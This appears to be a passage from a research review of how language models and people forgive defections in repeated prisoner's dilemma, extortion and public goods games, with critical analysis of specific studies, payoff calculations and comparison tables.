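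Romero and Rosokha also used different payoffs, with T, R, P and S set at 50, 32, 25 and 12. By the formula for an isolated defection, ignoring discounting, a partner gains from defecting in this game if the player forgives more than 10% of defections, compared with 33% under Axelrod's payoffs, so people in this experiment had good reason to be stricter than the models. Strictness may not fully explain their lower cooperation, though. Participants built their own strategies from if-then rules, and many included a rule to defect after several rounds of mutual cooperation.

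A more basic problem is that the comparison treats two different kinds of unfavourable condition as the same. In the human experiments, cooperation was unattractive when the game was likely to end soon or the temptation to defect was large. In the games with language models, the payoffs and length stayed fixed, and only the opponent's defection rate increased. Fontana and colleagues compare people in the first situation, most of whom defected in every round, with models in the second, whose play resembled grim trigger, and conclude that the models were more cooperative. But against an opponent that defects in 80% of rounds, grim trigger cooperates for little more than one round on average before defecting for good, so the supposed difference is only a move or two at the start of a 100-round game.

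The claim is more plausible for mild opponents. Against them, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 played like unconditional cooperators, who are uncommon among people in most laboratory conditions. But nobody knows how people would have treated the same opponents. *Facing the Grim Truth* comes closer to testing this, because it had people play the repeated game against computer opponents. Some participants had a persistent bias toward cooperation, so people might also have been fairly lenient with a random defector.

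### Later experiments

Other models of the same period were less forgiving. In *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, Chojnacki (2025) ran 250 games of up to 50 rounds between random defectors and Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral AI. The prompt presented the game as a choice between two investment projects, with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 0, and did not state the number of rounds.

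Mixtral usually began by defecting. It tended to switch to cooperation if the opponent cooperated in the first few rounds, but if the opponent defected early, it did not easily forgive and defected more often for the rest of the game. Against opponents that defected in less than 30% of rounds, Mixtral therefore defected about 20% of the time in some games and about 90% in others. Averaging over these games would make Mixtral look moderately forgiving, although it rarely played that way in any single game.

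The opponent's early moves can't explain all of this. Even with opponents that never defected, Mixtral defected in about 20% of rounds in some games and about 80% in others. The prompt was the same and the temperature was only 0.1, so small random differences seem to have grown over the course of a game, perhaps because an early defection in the log made later ones more likely. Chojnacki did not test this explanation. The different payoffs and wording also make it hard to compare Mixtral with Llama 2. Still, not all models of that generation were lenient toward occasional defectors.

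A comparison from October 2026 has much better matched human data but provides less evidence on forgiveness. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) tested five small open models in 100-round games. It took the payoffs (4, 3, 1 and 0), number of rounds and human results from *Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner's dilemma experiments* (Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues, 2022). In that experiment, 92 people played with the same partner throughout and 96 others changed partners every round, and none knew when the game would end.

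People cooperated in 56.1% of rounds with a fixed partner and in 28.5% with changing partners. Most of the models cooperated far more and did not become more careful when told that their partner would change. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round of both conditions, and Falcon and Gemma in at least 87%. Phi was the exception with a fixed partner, at 28%, but its cooperation rose to 50% with changing partners, whereas people's fell.

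High cooperation does not by itself show forgiveness. The models played against other language-model agents, with no scripted defectors. Qwen finished both games with 300 points, the score for 100 rounds of mutual cooperation, so its partner never defected and it had nothing to forgive. Gao and Raffo also prompted the models to act as human decision-makers with a limited ability to work out the best strategy, which may have influenced their choices. Each result comes from one run of 100 rounds, and these small models are far weaker than the leading models of 2026.

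Montero-Porras and colleagues found that people with a fixed partner split into three groups of similar size. One mostly experienced mutual cooperation, another mostly mutual defection, and the third a mixture. Some members of the mixed group kept cooperating even though their partners defected. A model could therefore match the human average of 56.1% without resembling a typical member of any group. Comparing how often people and models cooperate after a defection would be more informative. Gao and Raffo leave this for future work, although other researchers published such rates for more capable models in 2026.

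## Tournaments against classic strategies

Many tournament strategies, unlike random defectors, respond to how a player treats them. Forgiveness can therefore restore cooperation with some of them, while others exploit it. In 2025, Payne and Alloui-Cros entered language models in seven such tournaments and recorded how often each model cooperated after a partner exploited it. Anthropic's Claude forgave most often, OpenAI's models less often, and Google's Gemini hardly ever. The press widely repeated this ranking, but it comes from small models, and each tournament ran only once.

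### How the tournaments worked

Six of the tournaments included ten classic strategies, among them tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, grim trigger, an alternator and a random player. Others were suspicious tit-for-tat, which opens with a defection; win-stay lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one; and Bayesian, an adaptive program that estimates how its opponent behaves. These tournaments began with two copies of each strategy, two of an OpenAI model and two of a Gemini model. The seventh tournament, the "LLM Showdown", began with four copies each of an OpenAI model, a Gemini model, Claude 3 Haiku, Bayesian and the random player.

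The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints* lists OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. It notes that these models were small and in some cases already old. All are far weaker than the leading models of 2026.

Matches used Axelrod's payoffs and had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round, so they lasted 10, 4 or 1.3 rounds on average. The prompt gave the model this probability, the payoffs, the match history and the goal of maximising its total score. The model wrote a short rationale before each move, nearly 32,000 in total, for analysis.

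Each tournament had five phases. After each phase, the program divided each strategy's average points per move by the mean for all strategies, squared the result and multiplied the strategy's number of copies by it. It then rounded the results to whole numbers and kept the population constant by removing copies of the lowest scorer or adding copies of the highest.

Because the number of copies is rounded, small differences in score don't affect survival. The calculated thresholds for a strategy with two copies are about 12% above the mean score to gain a third and 13% below it to lose one, unless the final adjustment affects it. In one tournament, no strategy gained or lost a copy. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that a 25% chance of ending is a natural balancing point between cooperation and exploitation, but the scores may have been too close to change the number of copies.

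The table shows how many copies remained in the last phase of the six larger tournaments, all of which began with two copies of each player.

| Models and chance of ending | OpenAI | Gemini | Alternator | Random | Most copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, 10% | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Win-stay lose-shift, 6 |
| Older, 25% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Tit-for-tat, 3 |
| Newer, 10% | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Bayesian, 7 |
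| Newer, 25% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | All equal |
| Newer, 75% | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | Gemini, 16 |
| Newer, 10%, random player reintroduced | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Bayesian and generous tit-for-tat, 4 each |

These numbers come from the paper's population tables, which its text contradicts in two places. The text has the older OpenAI model losing ground at 25%, and it has Gemini finishing the last tournament listed with four copies instead of the table's three.

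### Forgiveness after being exploited

Payne and Alloui-Cros measured how often a model cooperated immediately after a round in which it cooperated and its partner defected. This measure is narrower than the forgiveness rate g, which also counts cooperation after both players defected.

| Tournament (newer models) | OpenAI | Gemini | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.5% | 3.4% | – |
| 25% | 18.5% | 1.7% | – |
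| 75% | 16.7% | 0% | – |
| 10%, random player reintroduced | 23.4% | 11.0% | – |
| LLM Showdown, 10% | 47.3% | 9.1% | 62.6% |

Claude's forgiveness rate is well above the 13% to 42% of first defections that people forgave in the error-free games discussed by Fudenberg and colleagues. The comparison is loose because Claude's rate also includes later defections in the same match.

The OpenAI model's forgiveness rate tripled from 15.5% in the first tournament to 47% in the Showdown, although the chance of a match ending was the same. Payne and Alloui-Cros think that the models recognised more sophisticated opponents in the Showdown and became more willing to cooperate. But the new opponents also changed the histories in which defections occurred. Even with an unchanged strategy, a model may forgive a lone defection after a long run of cooperation more readily than one in a hostile match. Under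 either explanation, at most one of the two rates can represent the model's general level of forgiveness.

The paper's head-to-head score tables cover grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift, but not the alternator or the random player. It does quote a rationale in which Gemini identified the alternator's pattern after seven rounds and decided to keep defecting, which is the best reply. By contrast, an OpenAI model had been defecting against a random player that had defected in eight of the last ten rounds, but chose to cooperate to see whether it could encourage its opponent to do the same.

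The paper gives the models' probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. These probabilities are needed to calculate whether a partner could have profited from the models' forgiveness. The next table shows a partner's average payoff over a long game, assuming that a model responds only to the last round and always with its Showdown probabilities.

| Model | Partner always cooperates | Partner alternates | Partner always defects |
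|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.94 | 3.08 | 3.06 |
| OpenAI | 2.96 | 2.09 | 1.94 |
| Gemini | 2.86 | 1.24 | 1.57 |

Only Claude would have given its partner a reason to defect, and the gain is small enough that sampling error could account for it. OpenAI's result is more surprising because its model forgave 47% of defections. With these payoffs, a player who forgives more than a third of defections and otherwise punishes for one round is exploitable. But after defecting against a cooperative partner, the OpenAI model returned to cooperation only 32% of the time, compared with 65% for Claude. Its punishments therefore tended to last several rounds, which lowered the payoff from defecting.

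### Why cooperation failed in the shortest games

In matches with a 75% chance of ending after each round, the newer OpenAI model cooperated in 95.7% of its moves and Gemini in 2.2%. The OpenAI model had disappeared by the third phase. 404 Media based its headline, "Gemini Is 'Strict and Punitive' While ChatGPT Is 'Catastrophically' Cooperative, Researchers Say", partly on this result.

The OpenAI model failed mainly because it opened with cooperation in matches that usually ended after one round. Even against grim trigger, constant cooperation would earn an expected 4 points per match here, compared with 5.3 for constant defection. Forgiveness had little to do with the failure, since the model retaliated in five of what seem to have been only six rounds in which it could respond to exploitation.

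Tit-for-tat and generous tit-for-tat, which also open with cooperation, disappeared in the same phase as the OpenAI model. The final population was 16 copies of Gemini and eight of suspicious tit-for-tat. Once defectors made up much of the population, an agent that opened with cooperation usually earned nothing and had no later rounds to recover.

The average scores understate how badly the OpenAI model did. It earned 2.17 points per move and Gemini 2.21, a difference Payne and Alloui-Cros find intriguingly small. The gap is probably small because Gemini's average includes the later phases, when the OpenAI model was no longer playing and Gemini mostly met other defectors, earning 1 point a round.

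### Why Claude finished ahead of OpenAI's model

Matches in the Showdown lasted ten rounds on average, and most opponents were cooperative. Claude 3 Haiku rose from four copies to five, while OpenAI's model fell to three. Gemini and Bayesian finished with six each, and the random player had no copies left.

Claude's forgiveness probably helped because it ended disputes sooner. If one copy of a model has just exploited another copy, the chance that both cooperate in the next round is 41% for Claude, 15% for OpenAI's model and 1% for Gemini. These figures are calculated from the Showdown rates, treating the two copies' choices as independent. Each player earns 3 points from a round of mutual cooperation and 1 point from a round of mutual defection. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe both Gemini and Bayesian as ruthless toward weaker players, so forgiveness carried some risk. But both opponents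 cooperated about 99% of the time after mutual cooperation, which probably limited the points Claude lost by forgiving.

Still, the result depends on one change between phases. OpenAI's model had one more copy than Claude in the second and third phases, then dropped from five copies to three in the fourth. The adjustment rule could have produced this drop even if the model scored only slightly lower than the others. If Claude, Gemini and Bayesian each gained a copy while the other two players' numbers held steady, the population would have been three over its limit of 20. The program would then have removed the last random player and two copies of the next-lowest scorer. If that was OpenAI's model, the outcome matches the published numbers exactly, although the paper does not report the intermediate steps.

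### What the rationales add

Payne and Alloui-Cros had two small language models label a tenth of the rationales. The labels recorded, among other things, whether a rationale contained any idea about what the opponent was doing. After an opponent's defection, OpenAI's models retaliated 76% of the time when the rationale contained such an idea and never when it did not. Gemini retaliated 97% of the time with such an idea and 85% without one.

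Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the written reasoning shapes the decision. However, the sample contains only about 23 OpenAI rationales that followed a defection and did not discuss the opponent. The model could also have overlooked the defection in the log, which would leave it no reason to discuss its opponent or retaliate. In one case, an OpenAI model's opponent had defected in the previous round, but the model wrote that both sides had cooperated throughout and then cooperated again. Payne and Alloui-Cros regard such errors as rare.

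### Tournaments with newer models

Newer models have not fit the company ranking. In Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Claude Sonnet 4 defected in all 50 trials after being exploited, so not all of Anthropic's later models share Claude 3 Haiku's forgiveness.

*Do LLMs Possess Strategic Intelligence?* describes a larger evolutionary tournament with 12 language models from four companies, 13 classic strategies and three learning algorithms. Most of the language models kept cooperating at high rates even in short matches, and only GPT-5-mini adjusted to game length in a sophisticated way. The mistake that eliminated GPT-4o mini was therefore common among language models, not just OpenAI's.

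*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) presents results from four newer models as independent support for the contrast between aggressive Gemini and cooperative OpenAI models. The method was quite different, in that each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each style of prompt, and a program then played them against one another. In a simulated population that began with equal numbers of each type, GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative strategies took over in up to 70% of runs.

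This does not show that GPT-5.4 Mini is itself forgiving, because it may have written poor aggressive strategies. With the standard prompt, they earned less than half as much as its cooperative ones. The evidence about Gemini is also weak. Aggressive strategies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash took over in 77% of runs in one condition, but they started with two thirds of the population, and the computer flipped a tenth of all moves. In the same condition, aggressive strategies from the other combinations of model and prompt took over in 52% to 73% of runs.

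### The tournament against 240 strategies

Singh and colleagues tested language models against a much wider field of 240 classic strategies and found that the models performed about as well as the best-known strategies, and in some cases better. They describe the models as nice, meaning they do not defect first, but also as provocable and generous. A model that forgave everything would probably have done worse, since a field of that size contains many strategies that exploit unconditional cooperation.

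The detailed figures on forgiveness are hard to use. An appendix table lists measures of cooperation, forgiveness and retaliation for 13 classic strategies, but it is unclear whether they describe a language model's play against each strategy or the strategy's own play. In the row for the random strategy, forgiveness is 43.3% and retaliation is 37.6%, but the two should add up to 100% if they cover the same occasions, as their definitions imply.

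The researchers also had opponents change strategy in the middle of a game. A switch from cooperation to defection tests how quickly the player stops forgiving. In each extra round that the player cooperates, it scores 1 point less than it would under mutual defection, and the defector scores 4 more. The opposite switch tests whether the player returns to cooperation once the opponent does. The models responded to changes within a few rounds.

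The paper's abstract, which Microsoft's website repeats, describes the models as "rivaling or surpassing human adaptability". But the paper's checklist marks the questions about human participants as not applicable, so the study did not have people play the same games for comparison. The finding that the models adjusted quickly is therefore better supported than any claim that they adjusted faster than people.

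### From belief to defection

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube examined more directly how a model's view of its opponent affects its moves. They used the small DeepSeek model that often mistook tit-for-tat for a constant defector, and split its written reasoning into sentences. After each sentence, they cut the reasoning short and asked the model which of five opponent types it faced and whether it would cooperate or defect. They used the probabilities it assigned to the options to track its belief and intended move through the reasoning.

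The table compares the answers before any reasoning with those after all of it. "Best move" is the average probability the model gave to the move that would serve it best against its actual opponent.

| Opponent | Identified correctly: before | After | Best move: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
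| Grim trigger | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

The first row is the most relevant to excess forgiveness. Before reasoning, the model almost always identified a constant defector, yet it still gave cooperation a probability of about two thirds. Reasoning hardly improved identification but raised the probability of defection to 94%. The initial leniency therefore did not come mainly from failing to identify the defector. An instruction-tuned model might also identify a defector and still cooperate, but this is conjecture, because a reasoning model forced to answer early may behave differently from one trained to answer directly.

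In its reasoning, the model tended to change its belief about the opponent before it changed its intended move. For all five opponents, changes in belief predicted later changes in the intended move better than the reverse. The model's belief about a constant defector typically settled 29% of the way through the text, and its belief about tit-for-tat at 88%. The intended move settled at 98%. In one game against an opponent that always cooperated, the model switched to defection about five sentences after it had firmly identified the opponent.

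This order suggests that belief guides the decision but does not prove it. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also removed individual sentences and found that some removals changed what the model was likely to write next. They did not replace a correct belief with a false one to test whether the move would change too, and they describe belief as only one influence on the decision.

The researchers also looked for ideas the model did not write down by translating its internal activity into the words it was most disposed to produce. In one round against tit-for-tat, words related to exploitation appeared in this readout about 600 tokens (word fragments) before the model first wrote "exploit". The model defected in that round, against a partner that would have returned its cooperation.

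In a thirty-round game against tit-for-tat, the model's average probability of defecting rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 73% in the last ten. In 95% of the rounds that ended with the model misidentifying tit-for-tat, it had identified the strategy correctly earlier in its reasoning.

Some of these misidentifications were not errors of reasoning, because after ten rounds of mutual defection, which is as far back as the log went, tit-for-tat looks exactly like a constant defector. The player can tell them apart only by cooperating and watching the response. If the partner always defects, cooperating once loses the player 1 point. If the partner is playing tit-for-tat, cooperating once lets the player restore cooperation. Given the 70% chance of another round stated in the prompt, the expected gain is about 3.6 points, even if the player defects once more while waiting to see the response.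 By this calculation, one attempt at forgiveness is worthwhile whenever the chance of facing tit-for-tat is above roughly 22%.

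## Small open models against extortionate opponents

An extortionate opponent falls between tit-for-tat and a constant defector. It rewards cooperation but defects often enough to gain more than the other player. Extortion is an awkward test of excess forgiveness because a player who always cooperates lets the opponent take most of the gains, yet could not earn more over a long game by playing any other way. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested five small open models against such opponents. They concluded that instruction-tuned models comply too readily with exploiters, and that reasoning models give up long-term cooperation for short-term gains.

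### Fixing the relation between two scores

In 2012, the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson found that one player in the iterated prisoner's dilemma can fix a linear relation between the two average scores, whatever the other player does. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, call the strategies that do this zero-determinant strategies, because the proof works by making a certain determinant equal zero. An extortionate strategy fixes the relation

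s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P)

where s_X is the extortioner's average score, s_Y is the other player's, and P is the payoff for mutual defection. The extortion factor χ is greater than 1. If χ is 3, the extortioner gains three points above P for every point that the other player gains above it.

The extortioner only needs to remember the last round. With Axelrod's payoffs, it cooperates with these probabilities:

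- 1 − 2φ(χ − 1) after both players cooperated
- 1 − φ(4χ + 1) after it cooperated and the other player defected
- φ(χ + 4) after it defected and the other player cooperated
- 0 after both defected

The extortioner can choose any φ up to 1/(4χ + 1), because a larger φ would make the second probability negative. With χ = 3 and φ at its maximum of 1/13, the four probabilities are 9/13, 0, 7/13 and 0.

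If the other player always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in a long-run share x of rounds, where x = (9/13)x + (7/13)(1 − x), so x is 7/11. The extortioner averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 3.73 points and the other player averages 3 × 7/11 = 1.91. These scores are 2.73 and 0.91 points above the payoff for mutual defection, a ratio of three to one.

Tit-for-tat is the fair member of the same family, with χ = 1 and φ = 1/5. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) defines generous versions by replacing P with R, the reward for mutual cooperation. A generous player with a factor of 3 falls three points below R for every point the other player falls below it. Its probabilities, in the same order, can be 1, 0.18, 1 and 0.36, so it always returns cooperation and sometimes forgives a defection.

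The table gives calculated long-run averages against these two strategies, first for the partner and then for the player.

| Player | Extortionate partner | Generous partner |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3.73 and 1.91 | 3 and 3 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, g = 1/3 | 2.68 and 1.56 | 3 and 3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 and 1 | 3 and 3 |
| Always defects | 1 and 1 | 0.69 and 2.23 |

Tit-for-tat does badly against the extortioner because neither side resumes cooperation after both have defected. Forgiveness helps both sides, but it helps the extortioner three times as much. Against generous tit-for-tat, a partner using this kind of extortion earns more than it would by always cooperating only if g is above 0.45. For a partner that alternates between cooperating and defecting, the threshold is 1/3, so alternation exploits moderate forgiveness more effectively.

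Refusing to cooperate makes sense if the extortioner might relent. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one side proposes an unequal split and the other can reject it, leaving both worse off. A scripted opponent never changes its strategy, so refusing to cooperate with it only loses points.

### How people responded

People often reject the offer anyway. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 biology students each played 60 rounds against one of four scripts. Two were the strong scripts described above, with a factor of 3, and two were mild versions with a factor of 1.5. The students did not know how long the game would last or that their opponent was a computer. The payoffs were Axelrod's, with each point worth ten euro cents.

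The students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds with extortioners and in 67.7% with generous partners. The difference grew during the game. Cooperation with generous partners rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten, but only from 30% to 40% with extortioners. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing a generous partner.

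Against the strong extortioner, a student who cooperated ten percentage points less often earned about 0.11 points less a round and lowered the extortioner's payoff by 0.29. The extortionate scripts outscored the students, but this resistance held them to an average of only about 2 points a round, while the generous scripts averaged about 2.4. Hilbe and colleagues attribute the students' resistance partly to a concern for fairness. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, people facing human extortioners also withheld cooperation, even though this lowered their own payoffs.

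The students in Hilbe and colleagues' experiment forgave 22% of defections and cooperated 81% of the time after their partner had cooperated. Their forgiveness rate was well below the level at which strong extortion would have earned more than cooperation.

This resistance can disappear in long games against an opponent known to be a computer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, repeated the experiment with 256 students and the two strong scripts, varying the number of rounds and whether students knew they were playing a computer. In 60-round games, and in 500-round games with an unidentified opponent, people again cooperated more with the generous script. But students who knew they were playing a computer for 500 rounds cooperated in 68.4% of rounds with the extortioner and 64.5% with the generous script. Their cooperation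 with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. They had apparently learned that cooperating raised their own scores, and minded the unequal split less when the opponent was a machine.

### Five models and two measures

Jung and colleagues reused all four scripts from the 2014 experiment. They tested two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B from Meta and Gemma 3 12B from Google, and three reasoning models: Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Olmo 3 7B Think from the Allen Institute for AI. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each script. The prompt gave the payoffs, the exact number of rounds and both players' earlier moves, and instructed the model to maximise its total score. Unlike the students, the models therefore knew when the game would end.

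The study summarises each model's behaviour with two differences:

- Cooperation gap = cooperation rate with generous partners − cooperation rate with extortionate partners
- Drop after betrayal = cooperation rate after mutual cooperation − cooperation rate after the model cooperated and the partner defected

The next table shows both measures, with calculated values for tit-for-tat over 30 rounds and the gap for Hilbe and colleagues' students.

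| Player | Cooperation gap | Drop after betrayal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| *Instruction-tuned average* | −0.03 | −0.07 |
| Qwen3 8B | +0.53 | +0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | +0.33 | +0.47 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| *Reasoning average* | +0.29 | +0.49 |
| Tit-for-tat (calculated) | +0.89 | +1 |
| Students | +0.34 | – |

Jung and colleagues interpret the instruction-tuned models' near-zero averages as "passive compliance", a reluctance to retaliate that leaves a model open to exploitation. The averages alone can't establish this, because a player who always defects has a gap of zero, just as an unconditional cooperator does. Wang and colleagues' experienced players had a gap of −0.04, almost the same as the instruction-tuned average, though they had probably learned which choices gave the highest payoff. That explanation is less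 likely for the models, which had only 30 rounds and no earlier games to learn from, but a near-zero gap doesn't rule it out.

The drop after betrayal measures forgiveness more closely, but it too leaves out the level of cooperation. Gemma's +0.14 could mean that it cooperated 100% of the time after mutual cooperation and 86% after a betrayal, which would be extremely forgiving, or 14% and 0%, which would show no forgiveness. Larger drops are more informative. Qwen3 must have cooperated at least 93% of the time after mutual cooperation and at most 7% after a betrayal.

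Llama showed the clearest sign of a problem, cooperating 28 percentage points more often after its partner had exploited it than after both had cooperated. It therefore forgave exploitation at least 28% of the time and broke off mutual cooperation at least 28% of the time. The published measures do not cover how Llama responded after its own defections, but if it responded in the same way, a partner would always do better by defecting, which would bring both a higher payoff and more cooperation.

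Jung and colleagues also plotted the two players' average scores. Against extortioners, the reasoning models' games clustered near mutual defection, while the instruction-tuned models' scores varied more and often left the extortioner ahead. They describe the first pattern as a failure of coordination and the second as vulnerability to exploitation. But strict tit-for-tat would also end in mutual defection against these scripts. And because an extortioner fixes the relation between the two scores, a model that lets the extortioner get further ahead also scores more itself. With a factor of 3, the extortioner scores more than it would from steady mutual cooperation only if the model averages above 1.67 points. The study does not report the averages as numbers, so it is unclear how often the instruction-tuned models passed that point.

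Two further tests in SODE don't suggest that the instruction-tuned models cooperate with everyone. In single-round games against strangers with no known record, these models cooperated only 20% of the time, compared with 60% for the reasoning models, although each model played just ten games. Both groups cooperated more with strangers who had good reputations. In the other test, five copies of a model played ten-round games in pairs. When two of the five had instructions to keep cooperating, the other three cooperated about 9 percentage points more if they were reasoning models and about 10 points less if they were instruction-tuned.

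### Why Qwen3 defected, and what a reminder changed

The written reasoning of Qwen3 shows one way in which a model can arrive at too much defection. In round 3 of one game, it let p stand for the probability that its partner would cooperate and compared its expected payoffs for the round:

- Cooperate: 3p
- Defect: 5p + 1(1 − p) = 4p + 1

If the opponent cooperates with probability p, defecting is always worth p + 1 points more than cooperating. In round 14 of one game, Qwen3 estimated from the history that p was about one half, which gave 1.5 points for cooperating and 3 for defecting. Qwen3 again chose to defect.

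This is correct for a single round, and for a whole game against a random opponent like the one Fontana and colleagues used. The scripts in SODE respond to the model's moves, so p falls when the model defects. By calculation, the strongly generous partner would cooperate with a constant defector only 31% of the time, and the defector would average 2.23 points a round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation. Against the strong extortioner, constant defection would earn 1 point a round and steady cooperation 1.91. Defecting against either opponent therefore earns less than the 3 points a round that Qwen3's estimate would suggest.

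Jung and colleagues say that Qwen3 made this calculation frequently, but they don't report how often. To test whether a short planning horizon was the problem, they added a sentence to the prompt reminding the model that the choice with the best immediate payoff might not lead to the highest total score. They tried this on only two models.

| Model | Gap: without reminder | With | Drop: without reminder | With |
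|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | +0.53 | +0.80 | +0.93 | +0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.12 | −0.10 | −0.28 | −0.18 |

These comparisons come from the paper's appendix. Its main summary table is misleading because it compares group averages without the reminder to results from a single model from each group with it. Qwen3 improved by 0.27, about half the improvement the table shows for reasoning models (+0.29 to +0.80). Llama barely changed, while the table shows instruction-tuned models getting slightly worse (−0.03 to −0.10). Llama's drop after betrayal moved a little in the right direction, but the paper gives no margin of error for either measure, and Llama still cooperated more after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation.

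For Qwen3, the reminder mainly increased cooperation with generous partners. Its cooperation with extortioners collapsed quickly with or without the reminder, and its response to betrayal was already strict. Qwen3 almost always continued mutual cooperation once it began, so its lower gap without the reminder probably came from games in which cooperation started late or never. The reminder therefore helped a model that defected too much, but it did not correct the one model that clearly rewarded betrayal.

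The original prompt had already asked for the highest total score, so the reminder gave Qwen3 no new goal. This supports Jung and colleagues' view that the model could reciprocate but did not always plan far enough ahead. Their claim that the reminder works for several reasoning models goes beyond the evidence, because they tested it only on Qwen3.

### Training type or something else?

Five models are too few to separate the effect of training type from other differences between them. A random ranking would place all three reasoning models above both instruction-tuned ones one time in ten, and even that order did not occur, because Olmo scored below Gemma on both measures. The reasoning group's average depends on Qwen3 and the DeepSeek model, which is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further on R1's output. The result could therefore reflect something that Qwen models share.

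Llama's behaviour may also come more from its model family than from instruction tuning. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, the much larger Llama 3.3 70B cooperated after 22.2% of its opponents' defections but after only 14.3% of their cooperative moves. Not all Llama models behave this way. The Llama 3 that Fontana and colleagues tested played much like grim trigger. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama defected in almost every round when it answered without reasoning first. The game's set-up evidently matters a great deal for models of this size.

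Larger models without a reasoning phase can distinguish extortionate partners from generous ones. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash play 20-round games against an extortionate script and a generous one. All three models cooperated more with the generous script. Claude 3.5 was highly cooperative with generous partners and usually played something close to tit-for-tat with extortioners. Models that answer without long reasoning therefore do not all comply passively with extortion.

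The reasoning models that followed them distinguished more sharply between generous and extortionate partners. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 together cooperated in 91.2% of rounds with generous partners and 17.7% with extortionate ones. This does not look like the short-sighted play that Jung and colleagues found in small reasoning models. The two studies are not directly comparable, because de Melo and colleagues used different payoffs and gave the models a description of the partner's reputation and pictures of its facial expressions. They also point out that their newer models differ from the older ones in training data, size and safety tuning as well as in reasoning. Results from their additional tests of open models were again less uniform. Llama 4 responded only weakly to the partner's strategy, and sometimes in the wrong direction.

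A better test would run the same model with and without its reasoning phase. Affonso did this for two models and found almost no difference in overall cooperation. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without reasoning and 26.5% with it, and the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 were within a percentage point. Across the study's 25 models, the company that made a model explained more of the variation in cooperation than reasoning ability did. But the overall rates combine many opponents, so a model could keep the same rate while becoming stricter with exploiters and more cooperative with everyone else.

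## Free riders in public goods games and other group settings

Withholding tokens in a public goods game hurts the other contributors as much as the free rider. A player who keeps contributing may therefore be forgiving the free rider or trying not to hurt the others, so the high contributions that several studies report for language models are weak evidence of excess forgiveness.

### Punishing one player without hurting the rest

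Suppose four players have 20 tokens each, and the pool multiplies contributions by 1.6. Each token in the pool returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so a player who contributes one token loses 0.6 and the other three gain 1.2 in total. If everyone contributes everything, each player finishes with 32 tokens. If one player keeps all 20, that player finishes with 44 and the others with 24.

The table shows what happens if some of the three contributors respond by withholding their own tokens.

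| Contributors who withhold | Free rider | Each who withholds | Each who still contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | – | 24 |
| One | 36 | 36 | 16 |
| Two | 28 | 28 | 8 |
| All three | 20 | 20 | – |

When the first contributor withholds, the free rider loses 8 tokens, but so does each of the two remaining contributors. The contributor who withholds gains 12 tokens, so retaliation looks the same as free riding from the outside. If the others respond by withholding too, contributions collapse.

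A single strict player can't deter a free rider. If the other two players still contribute fully, the free rider gets 36 tokens a round, more than the 32 from full cooperation. Constant free riding earns less than full cooperation only when the other three players together contribute fewer than 30 of their 60 tokens. The threshold for constant defection with Axelrod's payoffs is also one half, but here it applies to the other players' combined contributions.

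Sanctions aimed at individuals can punish a free rider without harming the other contributors. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) uses the same four players, 20 tokens and multiplier, and lets a player spend one token to take three from someone else. Spending four tokens this way cancels the 12 that a free rider gained. But each contributor would prefer that someone else spend them, so punishment becomes a second public good. Forgiving a free rider then means leaving them unpunished, which experimenters can observe separately from contributions.

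### What people do

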